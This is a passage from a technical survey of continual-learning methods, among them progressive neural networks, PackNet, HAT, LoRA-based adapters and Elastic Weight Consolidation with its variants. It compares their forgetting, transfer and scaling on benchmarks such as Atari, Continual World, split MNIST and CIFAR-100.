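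PG-ELLA could return to earlier tasks during these tests. Mendez, Wang and Eaton (2020), in *Lifelong Policy Gradient Learning of Factored Policies for Faster Training Without Forgetting*, tested it without allowing this. They used six collections of tasks, each with 20 or 50 variations of a simulated walking or running robot, and gave PG-ELLA the variations one after another. It forgot earlier tasks in all six collections and did worse than separate policies. One cause was that ELLA first trains a policy for each task alone, and the shared components may not be able to reproduce that policy.

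Their own method, LPG-FTW, searches directly for good coefficients using the existing library, then updates the library. It showed no forgetting in the six collections and learned faster than separate training. It also showed no forgetting on a harder set of 48 robot-arm tasks, but showed slight forgetting on a set of ten. It still needs task labels and assumes that tasks come from one fixed distribution.

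Deep networks need a different way to combine components because their layers don't add up to one linear model. In *Learning Shared Knowledge for Deep Lifelong Learning Using Deconvolutional Networks*, Lee, Stokes and Eaton (2019) gave each layer of an image-recognition network its own library. For each task, the network learns a transformation that turns the library into that layer's filters, which detect small patterns in an image. On ten tasks with only 170 training images each, the networks reached an average peak accuracy of 37.2%, compared with 34.3% for separate networks of slightly larger total size. On a second collection, larger separate networks reached 51.9%, compared with 49.1% for the shared system, even though the shared system had more parameters in total. Old tasks lost some accuracy because nothing in the training protected them, but a few later recovered.

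A recent method for large pretrained models is similar to ELLA. Engineers often adapt these models with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each task. Share, introduced in *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (Kaushik, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026), replaces the separate adapters with one shared set of components and a few coefficients per task. On six language tasks, Share trained about a hundredth as many parameters per task as LoRA, but its average score was 78.7, compared with 83.4 for separate adapters.

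Almost two-thirds of that gap came from the second task, judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Share scored 68.4% and separate adapters scored 86.8%. Always giving the more common answer would also score 68.4% on the standard validation set, so Share had probably learned nothing useful about this task. Its score did not change through the next four tasks, which would be perfect retention by a measure of forgetting.

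## Progressive Neural Networks and separate capacity for each task

ELLA's models share components, so an update for one task can also change the models for others. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) at Google DeepMind avoided this in *Progressive Neural Networks* by giving each task its own network and freezing that network after training. Newer networks can still use the features that older ones compute, so earlier learning can help with a new task.

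### Frozen columns and lateral connections

Rusu and colleagues call each network a column. The first column trains on task 1 in the ordinary way. When task 2 arrives, the training program freezes every weight in column 1 and adds a second column with random weights. Above the first layer, each layer of the new column takes input from the layer below it in its own column and, through "lateral" connections, from the same level of column 1. A third column reads from both earlier ones, and so on. Layer i of column k computes

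h(k,i) = f( W(k,i) h(k,i−1) + Σ over j<k of U(k,j,i) h(j,i−1) )

Here h(k,i) is the list of outputs of that layer. W(k,i) holds the weights inside column k, and U(k,j,i) holds the lateral weights from column j. The function f replaces negative values with zero.

Forgetting is impossible because lateral connections run only from older columns to newer ones. Column 3 depends only on weights in columns 1 to 3, which all stay frozen after task 3, so its output for a given input is the same after ten tasks as after three. Backward transfer is therefore always zero, and later learning can never improve performance on an old task, whereas in ELLA it often did.

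The system needs a task label at test time to select the right column. Fully separate networks would prevent forgetting just as well, so the case for progressive networks depends on how much the lateral connections speed up learning and how much they add to the model's size.

### How fast the network grows

Suppose every column has n units in each layer. Within a column, two neighboring layers need n² weights to connect them. Column k also needs n² lateral weights for each of the k−1 earlier columns, so it has kn² in all. Adding these up for K columns gives

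n² × (1 + 2 + … + K) = n² × K(K+1)/2

Ten tasks therefore need 55 times the weights of a single column at that level, while ten separate networks need 10 times.

In practice, Rusu and colleagues replaced the plain lateral connections with adapters. An adapter collects the outputs of all earlier columns at one level and rescales them by a learned number, because different columns may produce values of very different sizes. It then projects them down to the width of a single column, applies f, and passes the result to the new layer through another set of weights.

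An adapter's projection takes input from every earlier column, so it grows with each task. Rusu and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that adapters keep the number of lateral weights close to the size of the first column. In a fully connected layer, a projection to the full width n saves nothing, and ten columns need 64n² weights. Adapters do save weights in convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image. A projection with 1-by-1 filters has a sixteenth of the weights of a lateral connection with 4-by-4 filters, the size in one layer of the Atari networks. Ten columns would then need about 22 times the weights of one, far fewer than the 55 times needed without adapters but still more than twice the size of ten separate networks.

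Much of this capacity may be unnecessary. Rusu and colleagues measured how strongly the output depended on each feature and found that networks with more columns used a smaller share of the old features. The newest column also mattered less as the number of columns grew.

### Pong, Atari and mazes

The experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The score was the area under the agent's learning curve, as a percentage of the area for a single column trained only on the target game. A score of 200% means the agent earned twice as much reward as that column on average during training, whether by learning faster or by reaching a higher level of reward.

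One set of tasks used versions of the video game Pong with changes such as added noise or a flipped screen. Another used three Atari games as earlier tasks and 12 others as targets. The last used 3D mazes in which the agent collected good items and avoided bad ones. The table gives mean scores, with medians in parentheses.

| System | Pong variants | Atari | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the output layer only | 35% (7%) | 41% (21%) | 88% (85%) |
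| Fine-tuning the whole network | 181% (160%) | 133% (110%) | 235% (112%) |
| New column beside a frozen random one | 134% (131%) | 96% (95%) | 185% (108%) |
| Two progressive columns | 209% (169%) | 132% (112%) | 491% (115%) |
| Three progressive columns | 222% (183%) | 140% (111%) | not tested |
| Four progressive columns | not tested | 141% (116%) | not tested |

Two columns beat full fine-tuning on Pong but scored one percentage point lower on Atari. More columns helped a little. The mean for the mazes was 491% but the median was only 115%, so the high mean comes from a few levels with very large gains.

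The random column is a useful control because it adds size and connections but no earlier learning. It still raised the Pong score to 134%, so about a third of the gain from two columns required no knowledge of another game. On Atari, the random column gave no benefit.

Progressive networks seem to have coped better than fine-tuning with unhelpful earlier tasks. They learned faster than a fresh network on 8 of the 12 Atari targets, while full fine-tuning did so on 5. After training on Seaquest, for example, fine-tuning slowed learning on Gopher, but a progressive network still benefited. Transfer was worst when the new column relied entirely on old visual features. Rusu and colleagues suggest that these features may have quickly led the agent to a mediocre strategy that it then failed to improve.

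Each of these scores is the average of the best 3 of 25 runs, which all used different, randomly chosen settings. The scores show what a method can reach after a lot of tuning, but they are a poor guide to a typical run. No network had more than four columns, so the experiments did not test the long task sequences in which the network's growth becomes a problem.

They also left out an obvious competitor, fine-tuning one network from task to task and saving a copy after each. This prevents forgetting just as completely, and ten tasks need only ten networks' worth of weights. Rusu and colleagues mentioned the idea but objected that it is unclear which copy to start each new task from. Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024), in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested it by always starting from the latest copy. On ten modes of the Atari game Space Invaders,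 the saved copies reached an average success rate of 0.99, compared with 0.71 for progressive networks. On seven modes of Freeway, the figures were 0.81 and 0.47.

Modes of the same game are very similar, which favors fine-tuning. On a sequence of 20 robot tasks with less in common, progressive networks scored 0.41 and the fine-tuned copies 0.37. Malagón and colleagues' own system, CompoNet, did at least as well as both in all three tests (0.99, 0.94 and 0.42). Each new module takes as input the actions proposed by earlier modules rather than their hidden layers, so the number of weights grows only in proportion to the number of tasks.

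### Dividing up a network of fixed size

PackNet avoids growth by fitting several tasks into one network. Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, relied on the fact that a trained network can usually lose more than half its weights with little damage. The method repeats four steps:

1. Train the network on the current task.
2. In each layer, set the smallest 50% or 75% of this task's weights to zero.
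3. Retrain the remaining weights briefly to recover the lost accuracy, then freeze them.
4. Train the zeroed weights on the next task, with the frozen weights still active.

A stored mask for each task records which weights that task uses. At test time, the task label selects the mask, which switches off all weights added for later tasks. Outputs for earlier tasks therefore stay exactly the same, as in a progressive network.

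Mallya and Lazebnik started with a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and added three tasks, recognizing types of birds, cars and flowers. The table gives error rates with 75% pruning, averaged over all six orders of the added tasks.

| Task | Separate networks | PackNet | New output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4% | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Birds | 22.6% | 25.0% | 36.8% |
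| Cars | 14.0% | 15.8% | 56.4% |
| Flowers | 8.7% | 9.8% | 20.5% |
| Total storage | 2,173 MB | 595 MB | 562 MB |

PackNet came within about 2.5 points of separate networks on every task, using little more than a quarter of the storage. The increase in ImageNet errors came from pruning, before the network had learned anything new. A fixed network also has fewer free weights for each new task. If each task keeps a quarter of the weights still free, only about 7.5% of the network is left for the tenth task.

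PackNet's users have to decide in advance how much to prune. Hard attention to the task (HAT), by Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, learns the division during training. Each task has a value between 0 and 1 for every unit, and the network multiplies the unit's output by it. Training gradually pushes these values toward 0 or 1, while a penalty discourages the task from claiming units that no earlier task has used. For a weight that connects units i and j, HAT then multiplies the gradient by

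1 − min(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the highest values that any earlier task gave the two units. If both are 1, the weight cannot change. If either is 0, the weight is free, because no earlier task uses that connection. On random sequences of eight image datasets, HAT reduced forgetting by 45% to 80% relative to existing methods.

HAT has the same limit as PackNet. *AdaHAT* (2026) reports that such methods work well while there is spare capacity but get drastically worse once a long sequence of tasks has used it up. AdaHAT lets training make small changes to the weights of old tasks instead of blocking all changes. It outperformed HAT, especially on long sequences, so allowing a little forgetting worked better than preventing it once capacity had run out.

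*Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) gives up the guarantee against forgetting and uses two columns of fixed size, however many tasks arrive. An active column learns each new task, with lateral connections from a frozen "knowledge base". The knowledge base is then unfrozen and trained to reproduce the active column's outputs, while a version of Elastic Weight Consolidation penalizes changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Schwarz and colleagues report positive transfer with limited forgetting on handwritten alphabets, Atari games and 3D mazes. But because the penalty keeps only one running summary of all past tasks, the system remembers the oldest ones less well.

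### Adapters and prompts for language models

Separate capacity is much cheaper when all the tasks can share one frozen pretrained model, as they do with LoRA.

O-LoRA, introduced in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (2023), trains a new LoRA adapter for each task and keeps the earlier adapters fixed. An adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The r columns of B determine the directions in which the adapter can change the layer's output. O-LoRA pushes each new task toward directions that earlier tasks have not used, by adding a penalty to the loss. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) gives the penalty for old task i and new task t as

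‖Bᵢᵀ Bₜ‖²

This is zero when every direction of one adapter is at right angles to every direction of the other. Space is limited here too, since a layer with 1,024 outputs can hold at most 128 adapters of eight directions each without overlap. Even without overlap, answers on earlier tasks can change if several adapters are active together, because later layers mix the directions again.

Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive Prompts*, kept the model's weights fixed and trained a soft prompt for each task. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors that the model processes along with the text, as if they were words. The method joins each new prompt to those from earlier tasks, much as a new column reads from the older ones. With T5, a language model from Google, its average accuracy was more than 20% better than that of the best earlier method. The combined prompt gets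 longer with each task, so the model has more to process for later ones.

### The Continual World robot benchmark

Rusu and colleagues' random sets of Atari games are a poor test of transfer because many of the games have little in common. *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark built from related tasks. A simulated robot arm learns ten skills, such as hammering, closing a window and pulling out a peg, and then goes through the same ten again, with a million steps of practice on each of the 20 tasks. Every method tested used a separate output layer for each task.

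The benchmark measures forward transfer by how quickly the robot learns. If A is the average success rate during training on a task and A₀ is the same average for a fresh network, then

Forward transfer = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For example, an increase from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a score of 0.2. Faster learning raises this score, as it does in Thrun's comparisons but not in the formula from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato.

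| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Training on all stored experience | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |
| Joint training | 0.51 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Joint training with rescaled rewards | 0.65 | not applicable | not applicable |

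PackNet was clearly the best of the seven continual learning methods that Wołczyk and colleagues tested. It even beat joint training, which is usually the upper reference for performance. The researchers suggest that joint training suffered because reward sizes differ between tasks, which is not a problem when the robot learns one task at a time. Storing all past experience for replay did very badly, although replay usually works well in image classification.

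PackNet did less well on transfer. Wołczyk and colleagues estimated that a good learner should reach at least 0.46, the result of starting each task from whichever earlier task helped most. PackNet reached 0.19, about the same as fine-tuning with no protection. Its transfer was slightly lower in the second half of the sequence (0.17) than in the first (0.21), although the robot had already learned all of those tasks. PackNet gave each repeated task a new share of the network, as if the task were new. It also had to know the number of tasks in advance to set the size of each share.

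PackNet did much worse when Malagón and colleagues ran the same sequence with newer versions of the tasks. Its success rate was 0.24, below both progressive networks (0.41) and saved copies (0.37). *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) explains that the new versions corrected faults in the original reward functions. They also use 39 numbers to describe each situation to the robot, up from 12 in the original benchmark. These changes affected how much the tasks could help one another. Malagón and colleagues recalculated the reference value for transfer and got −0.06, so even the best earlier task was on average no help. The standard deviations were also large, at 0.40 or more for all three methods. PackNet's earlier score of 0.80 is therefore weak evidence about how it would do on other robot tasks, or even on corrected versions of the same ones.

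### Limits of the benchmarks

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, compared seven benchmarks and concluded that none is ideal. They also found no standard way to measure how well a method scales to many tasks, a gap that matters most for methods that add capacity. Some papers report the size of the final model, and others report memory, computation or the amount of practice needed.

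Some newer benchmarks use more realistic robots. *CRoSS* (Denker, 2026) simulates a two-wheeled robot with a camera and distance sensor, and a seven-jointed arm whose reaching tasks partly follow Continual World. Richer sensors could address a limit that Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledged in Continual World, where the robot cannot tell which task it is facing from the 12 numbers it receives.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*. They argue that an agent should eventually learn through one uninterrupted lifetime, without anyone announcing new tasks or resetting the world to its starting state. Continual World includes both announcements and resets. Progressive networks, PackNet, HAT and CompoNet all need the announcements to know when to freeze old weights and set aside new capacity. Meinert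 and colleagues also warn against tuning a method on an agent's complete lifetime, because an agent with only one life could not do this. Wołczyk and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximize its average performance on Continual World.

Results are harder to interpret without these aids. Meinert and colleagues describe an experiment in Jelly Bean World, a simulated grid world, in which an agent learned in a single run while the rewards changed without warning. The experiment measured how much reward the agent collected as conditions changed but did not separately test whether the agent had kept its earlier abilities.

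## Elastic Weight Consolidation and the penalty on changing important weights

PackNet freezes some weights completely and leaves the rest free. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) instead lets every weight change, but penalizes changes more heavily for weights that matter more to earlier tasks. The network stays the same size, and the method itself keeps no old examples. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, took the idea from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons grow and stay enlarged while it learns other things, and the mouse loses the skill if those connections are erased.

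A large network can usually do a task equally well with many different weight settings, so some good solution for task B probably lies close to the one that training found for task A. EWC relies on this and uses its penalty to steer training toward such a solution.

### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights θ given the data. The data for task A produce a posterior, a probability distribution that favors weights that fit A. When the data for task B arrive, the posterior from task A becomes the prior for task B:

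log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

The first term on the right is B's loss with the sign reversed, and only the second depends on A. A learner with the exact posterior could throw away A's data and lose nothing. But nobody can store the exact posterior for a large network, so EWC approximates it in three steps:

1. Replace the posterior with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, centered on θ_A, the weights at the end of training on A. The slope of −log p(θ | A) is zero there, so near θ_A the function is roughly a bowl, ½(θ − θ_A)ᵀH(θ − θ_A), where H is again the matrix of second derivatives.
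2. Replace H with N × F, where N is the number of examples of task A and F is the Fisher information matrix, which is much easier to compute.
3. Keep only the diagonal of F, which has one number for each weight.

The Fisher information of a weight measures how sensitive the network's predictions are to that weight. To compute it, take the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to an answer y for an input x, and find how fast it changes as the weight changes. Then square this slope and average over many inputs and answers:

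Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θᵢ)²

If a small change in the weight alters the predictions a lot, Fᵢ is large.

Keeping only the diagonal saves a lot of memory. A digit classifier with two hidden layers of 400 units has about 478,000 weights, so the full matrix would have about 229 billion entries. But without the rest of the matrix, EWC ignores how weights interact. Changing either of two weights alone might matter a lot, even if the effects cancel out when both change together. ELLA stored the full matrix for each task, which is one reason it was practical only for small models.

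With these approximations, the loss for task B becomes

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)²

The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and it pulls harder on the more important weights. Huszár (2017) points out in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* that λ takes the place of N. Experimenters tune λ to balance keeping A against learning B.

### An example with two weights

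Suppose a network has only two weights and training on task A ends at (1, 1), with Fisher values of 10 and 0.1. Task B's loss is half the squared distance to (0, 0), and λ is 1. For simplicity, assume that A's loss is exactly the bowl that EWC uses to approximate it:

L_A = ½[10(θ₁ − 1)² + 0.1(θ₂ − 1)²]

Setting the slope of the combined loss to zero gives a value of F/(F + 1) for each weight. EWC therefore keeps the first weight near 1 and lets the second move most of the way to 0. The table compares this result with the result of using the same penalty, 5.05 (the average of the two Fisher values), on both weights.

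| Training on task B | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (0, 0) | 5.05 | 0 |
| Equal penalty of 5.05 | (0.835, 0.835) | 0.138 | 0.697 |
| EWC | (0.909, 0.091) | 0.083 | 0.417 |
| All weights frozen | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The equal penalty does worse than EWC on both tasks because it holds the second weight in place, although task A hardly uses it, and lets the first weight move too far. EWC's advantage depends entirely on the Fisher values being right.

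### Shuffled digits

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on permuted MNIST. Each task uses the same handwritten digits but applies its own fixed, random shuffle to the pixels of every image. Every shuffle is equally hard for a fully connected network, because its architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbors.

Ordinary training on three tasks in turn, each with the image pixels shuffled differently, caused severe forgetting. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and kept its accuracy on the old ones.

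A longer test compared EWC with dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training. In earlier work, dropout had given reasonable results on at most two shuffles. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings and reported the best. Dropout got much worse as tasks were added, while EWC's error rate rose only modestly.

They also compared the weights' Fisher values across tasks to see whether the tasks used the same weights. When only an 8-by-8 square in the middle of the image was shuffled, the tasks relied on similar weights throughout the network. When almost the whole image was shuffled, they used mostly separate weights in the early layers but still shared weights near the output. The images in such tasks have little in common, but the ten possible answers are the same.

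### Ten Atari games

The other test used reinforcement learning. Each run used ten games chosen at random from 19 that a standard agent could learn to play at human level. The agent practiced the games in random order and returned to each one several times. Its score on each game ranged from 0 for random play to 1 for human level or better, so the maximum total was 10.

The agent learned to play several games with EWC, but it did not score as high as ten separate networks. Without EWC, it never learned more than one game, and its total score stayed below 1.

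The agent also had help beyond the penalty:

- A task-recognition system worked out from the screen which game the agent was playing, and could add a new game to its list.
- The agent had a separate replay buffer of recent experience for each game that this system identified.
- Each layer had its own biases and multipliers ("gains") for each game, so a small part of the network was not shared.
- The network had about four times as many weights as the standard one.

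EWC was helped by a system that recognized which of the ten unlabeled games the agent was playing. Giving the agent the true label for each game improved its score only modestly, which suggests that the recognition system worked well. The agent also returned to games it had played before and could relearn what it had lost, which made the test easier than a single pass through all ten. The penalty for a game began only after the agent had practiced it for 20 million frames.

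Kirkpatrick and colleagues then tested the Fisher values by adding random noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise that mostly spared the weights with high Fisher values did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the values contained useful information. But noise confined to changes that, according to the Fisher values, should have had no effect did as much harm as the noise that mostly spared important weights. They concluded that EWC underestimates the importance of some weights.

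### How to combine several old tasks

The derivation above covers two tasks. For a third, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested adding a separate penalty for each earlier task, centered on the weights at the end of that task. Huszár objected that this counts the earliest tasks more than once. The weights after task B are a compromise between A and B, because EWC held them near A's solution. A penalty centered on those weights therefore already includes A, and another penalty centered on A's own solution counts it again.

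A made-up example with a single weight shows the problem. Suppose tasks A, B and C each have a loss of half the squared distance between the weight and that task's best value, which is 1 for A and 0 for B and C. All Fisher values and λ are 1. Joint training would bring the weight to the average of the three best values, 1/3.

EWC sets the weight to 1 after task A and 0.5 after task B. With separate penalties around 1 and 0.5, it ends task C at (1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.5, which is too close to A's value. Huszár instead proposes a single penalty around the latest weights, using the sum of all earlier Fisher values. In this example, the penalty has strength 2 around 0.5 and gives (2 × 0.5 + 0)/3 = 1/3, the same as joint training.

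The single penalty also needs only one set of old weights and one running sum of Fisher values, no matter how many tasks arrive. The advantage of separate penalties is that the learner can drop an old task's penalty and retrain on that task's data if the data become available again. Huszár showed how to move the centers of the separate penalties so that this works without double counting.

The DeepMind team replied in 2018 that the original penalty worked in practice, regardless of how it was derived. Huszár had already noted that tuning λ for each task could hide the penalty's bias toward early tasks, because a larger λ for later tasks offsets it. Good results with a tuned penalty therefore do not settle the argument, and Huszár was right about the mathematics.

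Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, compared EWC with online EWC, which keeps one running penalty and lets old contributions fade. Online EWC had higher final accuracy in all 18 of their class-incremental image tests. The fading may account for some of this difference, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of double counting.

### Other ways to decide what to protect

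Synaptic Intelligence (SI) measures how much each weight contributed to reducing the loss during training. At every step, SI multiplies the weight's change by the slope of the loss and adds the result to a running total. At the end of the task, it divides this total by the square of the weight's overall change. Suppose the loss for one weight is ½F(θ − θ*)², where θ* is the best value. Moving a distance Δ to reach θ* lowers the loss by ½FΔ², and dividing by Δ² leaves F/2. In this ideal case, SI gives the same importance as EWC up to a constant factor, without EWC's separate calculation after training.

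Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) estimates a weight's importance by measuring how much the overall size of the network's outputs changes when the weight changes. This calculation doesn't require correct answers, so it can use unlabeled data.

Benzing (2020) presents theoretical and experimental evidence that EWC, SI and MAS are closely related despite their different origins, and that SI and MAS roughly track the square root of the Fisher information. All three methods assign one importance value to each weight and use a quadratic penalty, so they share the weaknesses of that design.

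Learning without Forgetting (LwF) protects the network's outputs. Before training on task B, it runs B's images through the old network and records the outputs for task A. Training then includes a term that penalizes changes to those outputs, but not changes to the weights themselves. LwF needs no images from A, but the recorded outputs are informative only if B's images resemble A's closely enough. For example, a network trained on ordinary digits gives uninformative outputs for digits with shuffled pixels, which resemble noise.

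### The same methods on pairs of digits

The permuted-digit test is usually domain-incremental, because shuffling the pixels of a 3 doesn't change its label. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (Van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) tested the same methods in all three settings, on both permuted and split MNIST. The split version uses the five pairs of digits described earlier. The table gives average accuracy on the pairs, to the nearest percentage point.

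| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 87% | 59% | 20% |
| EWC | 99% | 64% | 20% |
| SI | 99% | 65% | 20% |
| LwF | over 99% | 72% | 24% |
| Replay of generated images | over 99% | 96% | 91% |
| Joint training | over 99% | 98% | 98% |

With the task label, all the methods perform similarly and very well. Without it, EWC and SI are only a few points better than no protection. When the network has to choose among all ten digits, they are no better than no protection, with the accuracy of a network that can recognize only the last pair of digits. Replay is the only approach in the table that works in all three settings.

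Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, also reported that weight penalties failed in the class-incremental setting while simple replay did well. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, argued that permuted digits are an unrealistically favorable test for methods such as EWC and that researchers should test without task labels.

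The failure also occurs in larger networks trained on photographs. Liu and Chang divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a collection of small color photographs, into equal groups and used EWC to train a larger network on one group at a time. Its final accuracy was 17.8% with five groups, 10.6% with ten and 5.5% with 20. A network that could classify only the last group would score at most 20%, 10% and 5%, respectively.

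### Why the penalty fails when all the classes compete

An exact posterior would work in the class-incremental setting too, because Bayes' rule does not depend on how the model is tested. EWC struggles there because it replaces that posterior with a quadratic approximation around a single setting of the weights.

A network that has just learned to recognize a 1 might give an image of a 1 a score of 10 for "1" and 0 for "8". When it converts these scores into probabilities, the probability of "8" is only about 0.00005. Small changes to the score for "8" barely change the probabilities, so the Fisher information for that output's bias (a number added directly to its score) is also about 0.00005.

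Suppose that training on 8s raises this bias by 20. EWC estimates that the loss on the image of the 1 will increase by ½ × 0.00005 × 20², or about 0.01. The true increase is about 10, because the score for "8" is now 20 and the network classifies the 1 as an 8. The estimate is too low because the loss is flat near the old weights but rises steeply further away, and the Fisher information is calculated only at the old weights.

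The problem is even worse if the output for "8" was not used in earlier training, as often happens when the experimenter adds outputs along with new classes. The weights leading into that output then have a Fisher information of exactly zero, so the network can raise the scores of the newest digits for every image without any penalty. It may still be able to tell a 0 from a 1 if those are its only choices, which explains why the same method can score 99% in one column and 20% in another.

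A larger λ does not solve this. It keeps the old weights closer to their earlier values, but it has little or no effect on the weights of the new outputs, because λ multiplies each weight's importance and theirs is at or near zero. It also does not provide the missing comparisons between digits from different pairs.

The domain-incremental test on pairs is hard for a different reason. Every pair uses the same two outputs, so a 4 and a 9 need opposite answers even though they look alike. Training on the 9 probably has to change some of the weights that matter most for the 4, so a penalty can only improve accuracy on one digit by lowering it on the other.

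Permuted MNIST avoids both problems. Every task uses all ten outputs, so training never lowers the outputs for old answers as a group. Images shuffled in different ways also have so little in common that the network can use separate weights for them in its early layers, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues found. In Van de Ven and Tolias's domain-incremental version with ten shuffles, EWC scored about 94%, compared with 79% for sequential fine-tuning. When they required the network to name both the digit and the shuffle, a choice among 100 classes, EWC fell to about 25%, while replay of generated images still reached 92%.

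LwF was the best of the three regularization methods on pairs of digits, but on ten permuted-digit tasks it scored only about 73% in the domain-incremental setting, lower than sequential fine-tuning. A researcher who tested only on permuted digits would have chosen EWC over LwF.

A finer approximation than EWC's helps most where EWC already works. *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ritter, Botev and Barber, 2018) keeps information about how weights within a layer interact. Its penalty reached over 90% accuracy across 50 shuffled versions of MNIST. But the penalty is still quadratic around one point, so, like EWC's, it can miss a rise in the loss far from that point.

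### Repairing the importance estimates

Part of EWC's poor record comes from how implementations usually compute the Fisher information. The definition uses labels sampled from the network's own predictions, but many implementations use the correct labels from the training data, which gives the "empirical Fisher". The gradient of the loss with respect to output k is then pₖ − yₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

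This slope almost disappears when the network is right and confident. The squared slope is 0.01 when the correct class has a probability of 0.9, and 0.0001 when the probability is 0.99. EWC computes importance at the end of training, when the network is right and confident on most examples, so the examples it has learned best receive the least protection.

Mislabeled examples increase the measured importance of weights. Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, trained small networks on data with 5% of the labels deliberately wrong. The mislabeled examples supplied 78% of the total importance because the networks fitted them badly, which made their loss gradients large.

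Liu and Chang propose a simple fix, EWC-DR, which reverses the sign of every output score only while computing the importance values. A confident correct answer then produces a large slope, as a confident mistake would. They also found that MAS needlessly protects weights behind large negative scores, which belong to answers the network has already ruled out.

The table gives their final accuracy on CIFAR-100 with equal groups of classes.

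| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 17.8% | 10.6% | 5.5% |
| SI | 13.1% | 9.9% | 8.0% |
| Online EWC | 26.1% | 17.5% | 11.5% |
| MAS | 29.5% | 23.4% | 13.2% |
| EWC-DR | 46.9% | 29.4% | 18.0% |

Better importance values clearly help, so a model trained with a weight penalty can do better than one that remembers only the last group. But EWC-DR still loses most of its accuracy as the number of groups grows.

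Liu and Chang's largest gains came in tests where the first task had about half of the classes, which suits a stable learner. On CIFAR-100 with 50 classes in the first task, a network could in principle score 50% by keeping those classes perfectly and learning nothing afterward. When the other 50 classes arrived in five groups, EWC-DR ended at 50.2% and EWC at 14.6%.

In the supplement to *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026), EWC-DR even beat iCaRL, a replay method that stored 20 images per old class, by 63.8% to 58.6%. These figures are averages over all stages of training, including the first, when there is nothing to forget. On a harder task with 20 equal groups, EWC-DR averaged 35.3%, while PASS and FeTrIL, which also store no images, reached 41.8% and 43.2%.

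### Where weight penalties still help

Wiest tested a different correction, IEWC, on a wider range of problems. IEWC divides each example's contribution by the squared size of the gradient at the network's output, so that well-learned and badly learned examples count about equally. A small constant in the divisor prevents division by zero. Unlike EWC-DR, IEWC also works for problems other than classification.

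| Problem | Measure | Sequential fine-tuning | EWC | IEWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects in artwork and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | accuracy | 29.0% | 59.8% | 63.3% |
| Language tasks, model with 3 billion weights | score | 57.6% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Forecasting weather, electricity use and traffic | error | 0.273 | 0.239 | 0.242 |
| Outlining objects in photographs | overlap with the correct outline | 9.2% | 9.5% | 46.8% |
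| Generating digits | error | 0.068 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

Plain EWC doubled accuracy on ImageNet-R and more than halved the error in generating digits, but it gained only about two points on the language tasks. It was almost useless when the network learned to outline 15 kinds of object and then five more. This resembles its failure on pairs of digits, since in both tests new classes compete with old ones. Forecasting and image generation have no classes that drop out of the training data, which may be why plain EWC was enough there.

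IEWC's large gain in the outlining test suggests that bad importance values caused much of that failure. But these figures are probably somewhat optimistic because they come from the best settings found for each method. Wiest ran a stricter test on two of the problems, choosing the penalty strength on separate validation data before looking at the test data. IEWC beat EWC by 2.0 percentage points on ImageNet-R, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.1, and did about as well as EWC on the language tasks.

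Liu and Chang also tried their correction, EWC-DR, on a pretrained model that answers questions about images. After the model had learned four tasks in sequence, its average accuracy was 52.6% with EWC-DR and 43.0% with EWC. Both versions learned each new task equally well, so the whole difference came from forgetting. On the second task, judging whether a statement about two photographs is true, accuracy with EWC fell from 72.9% to 52.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy with EWC-DR was still 66.5%.

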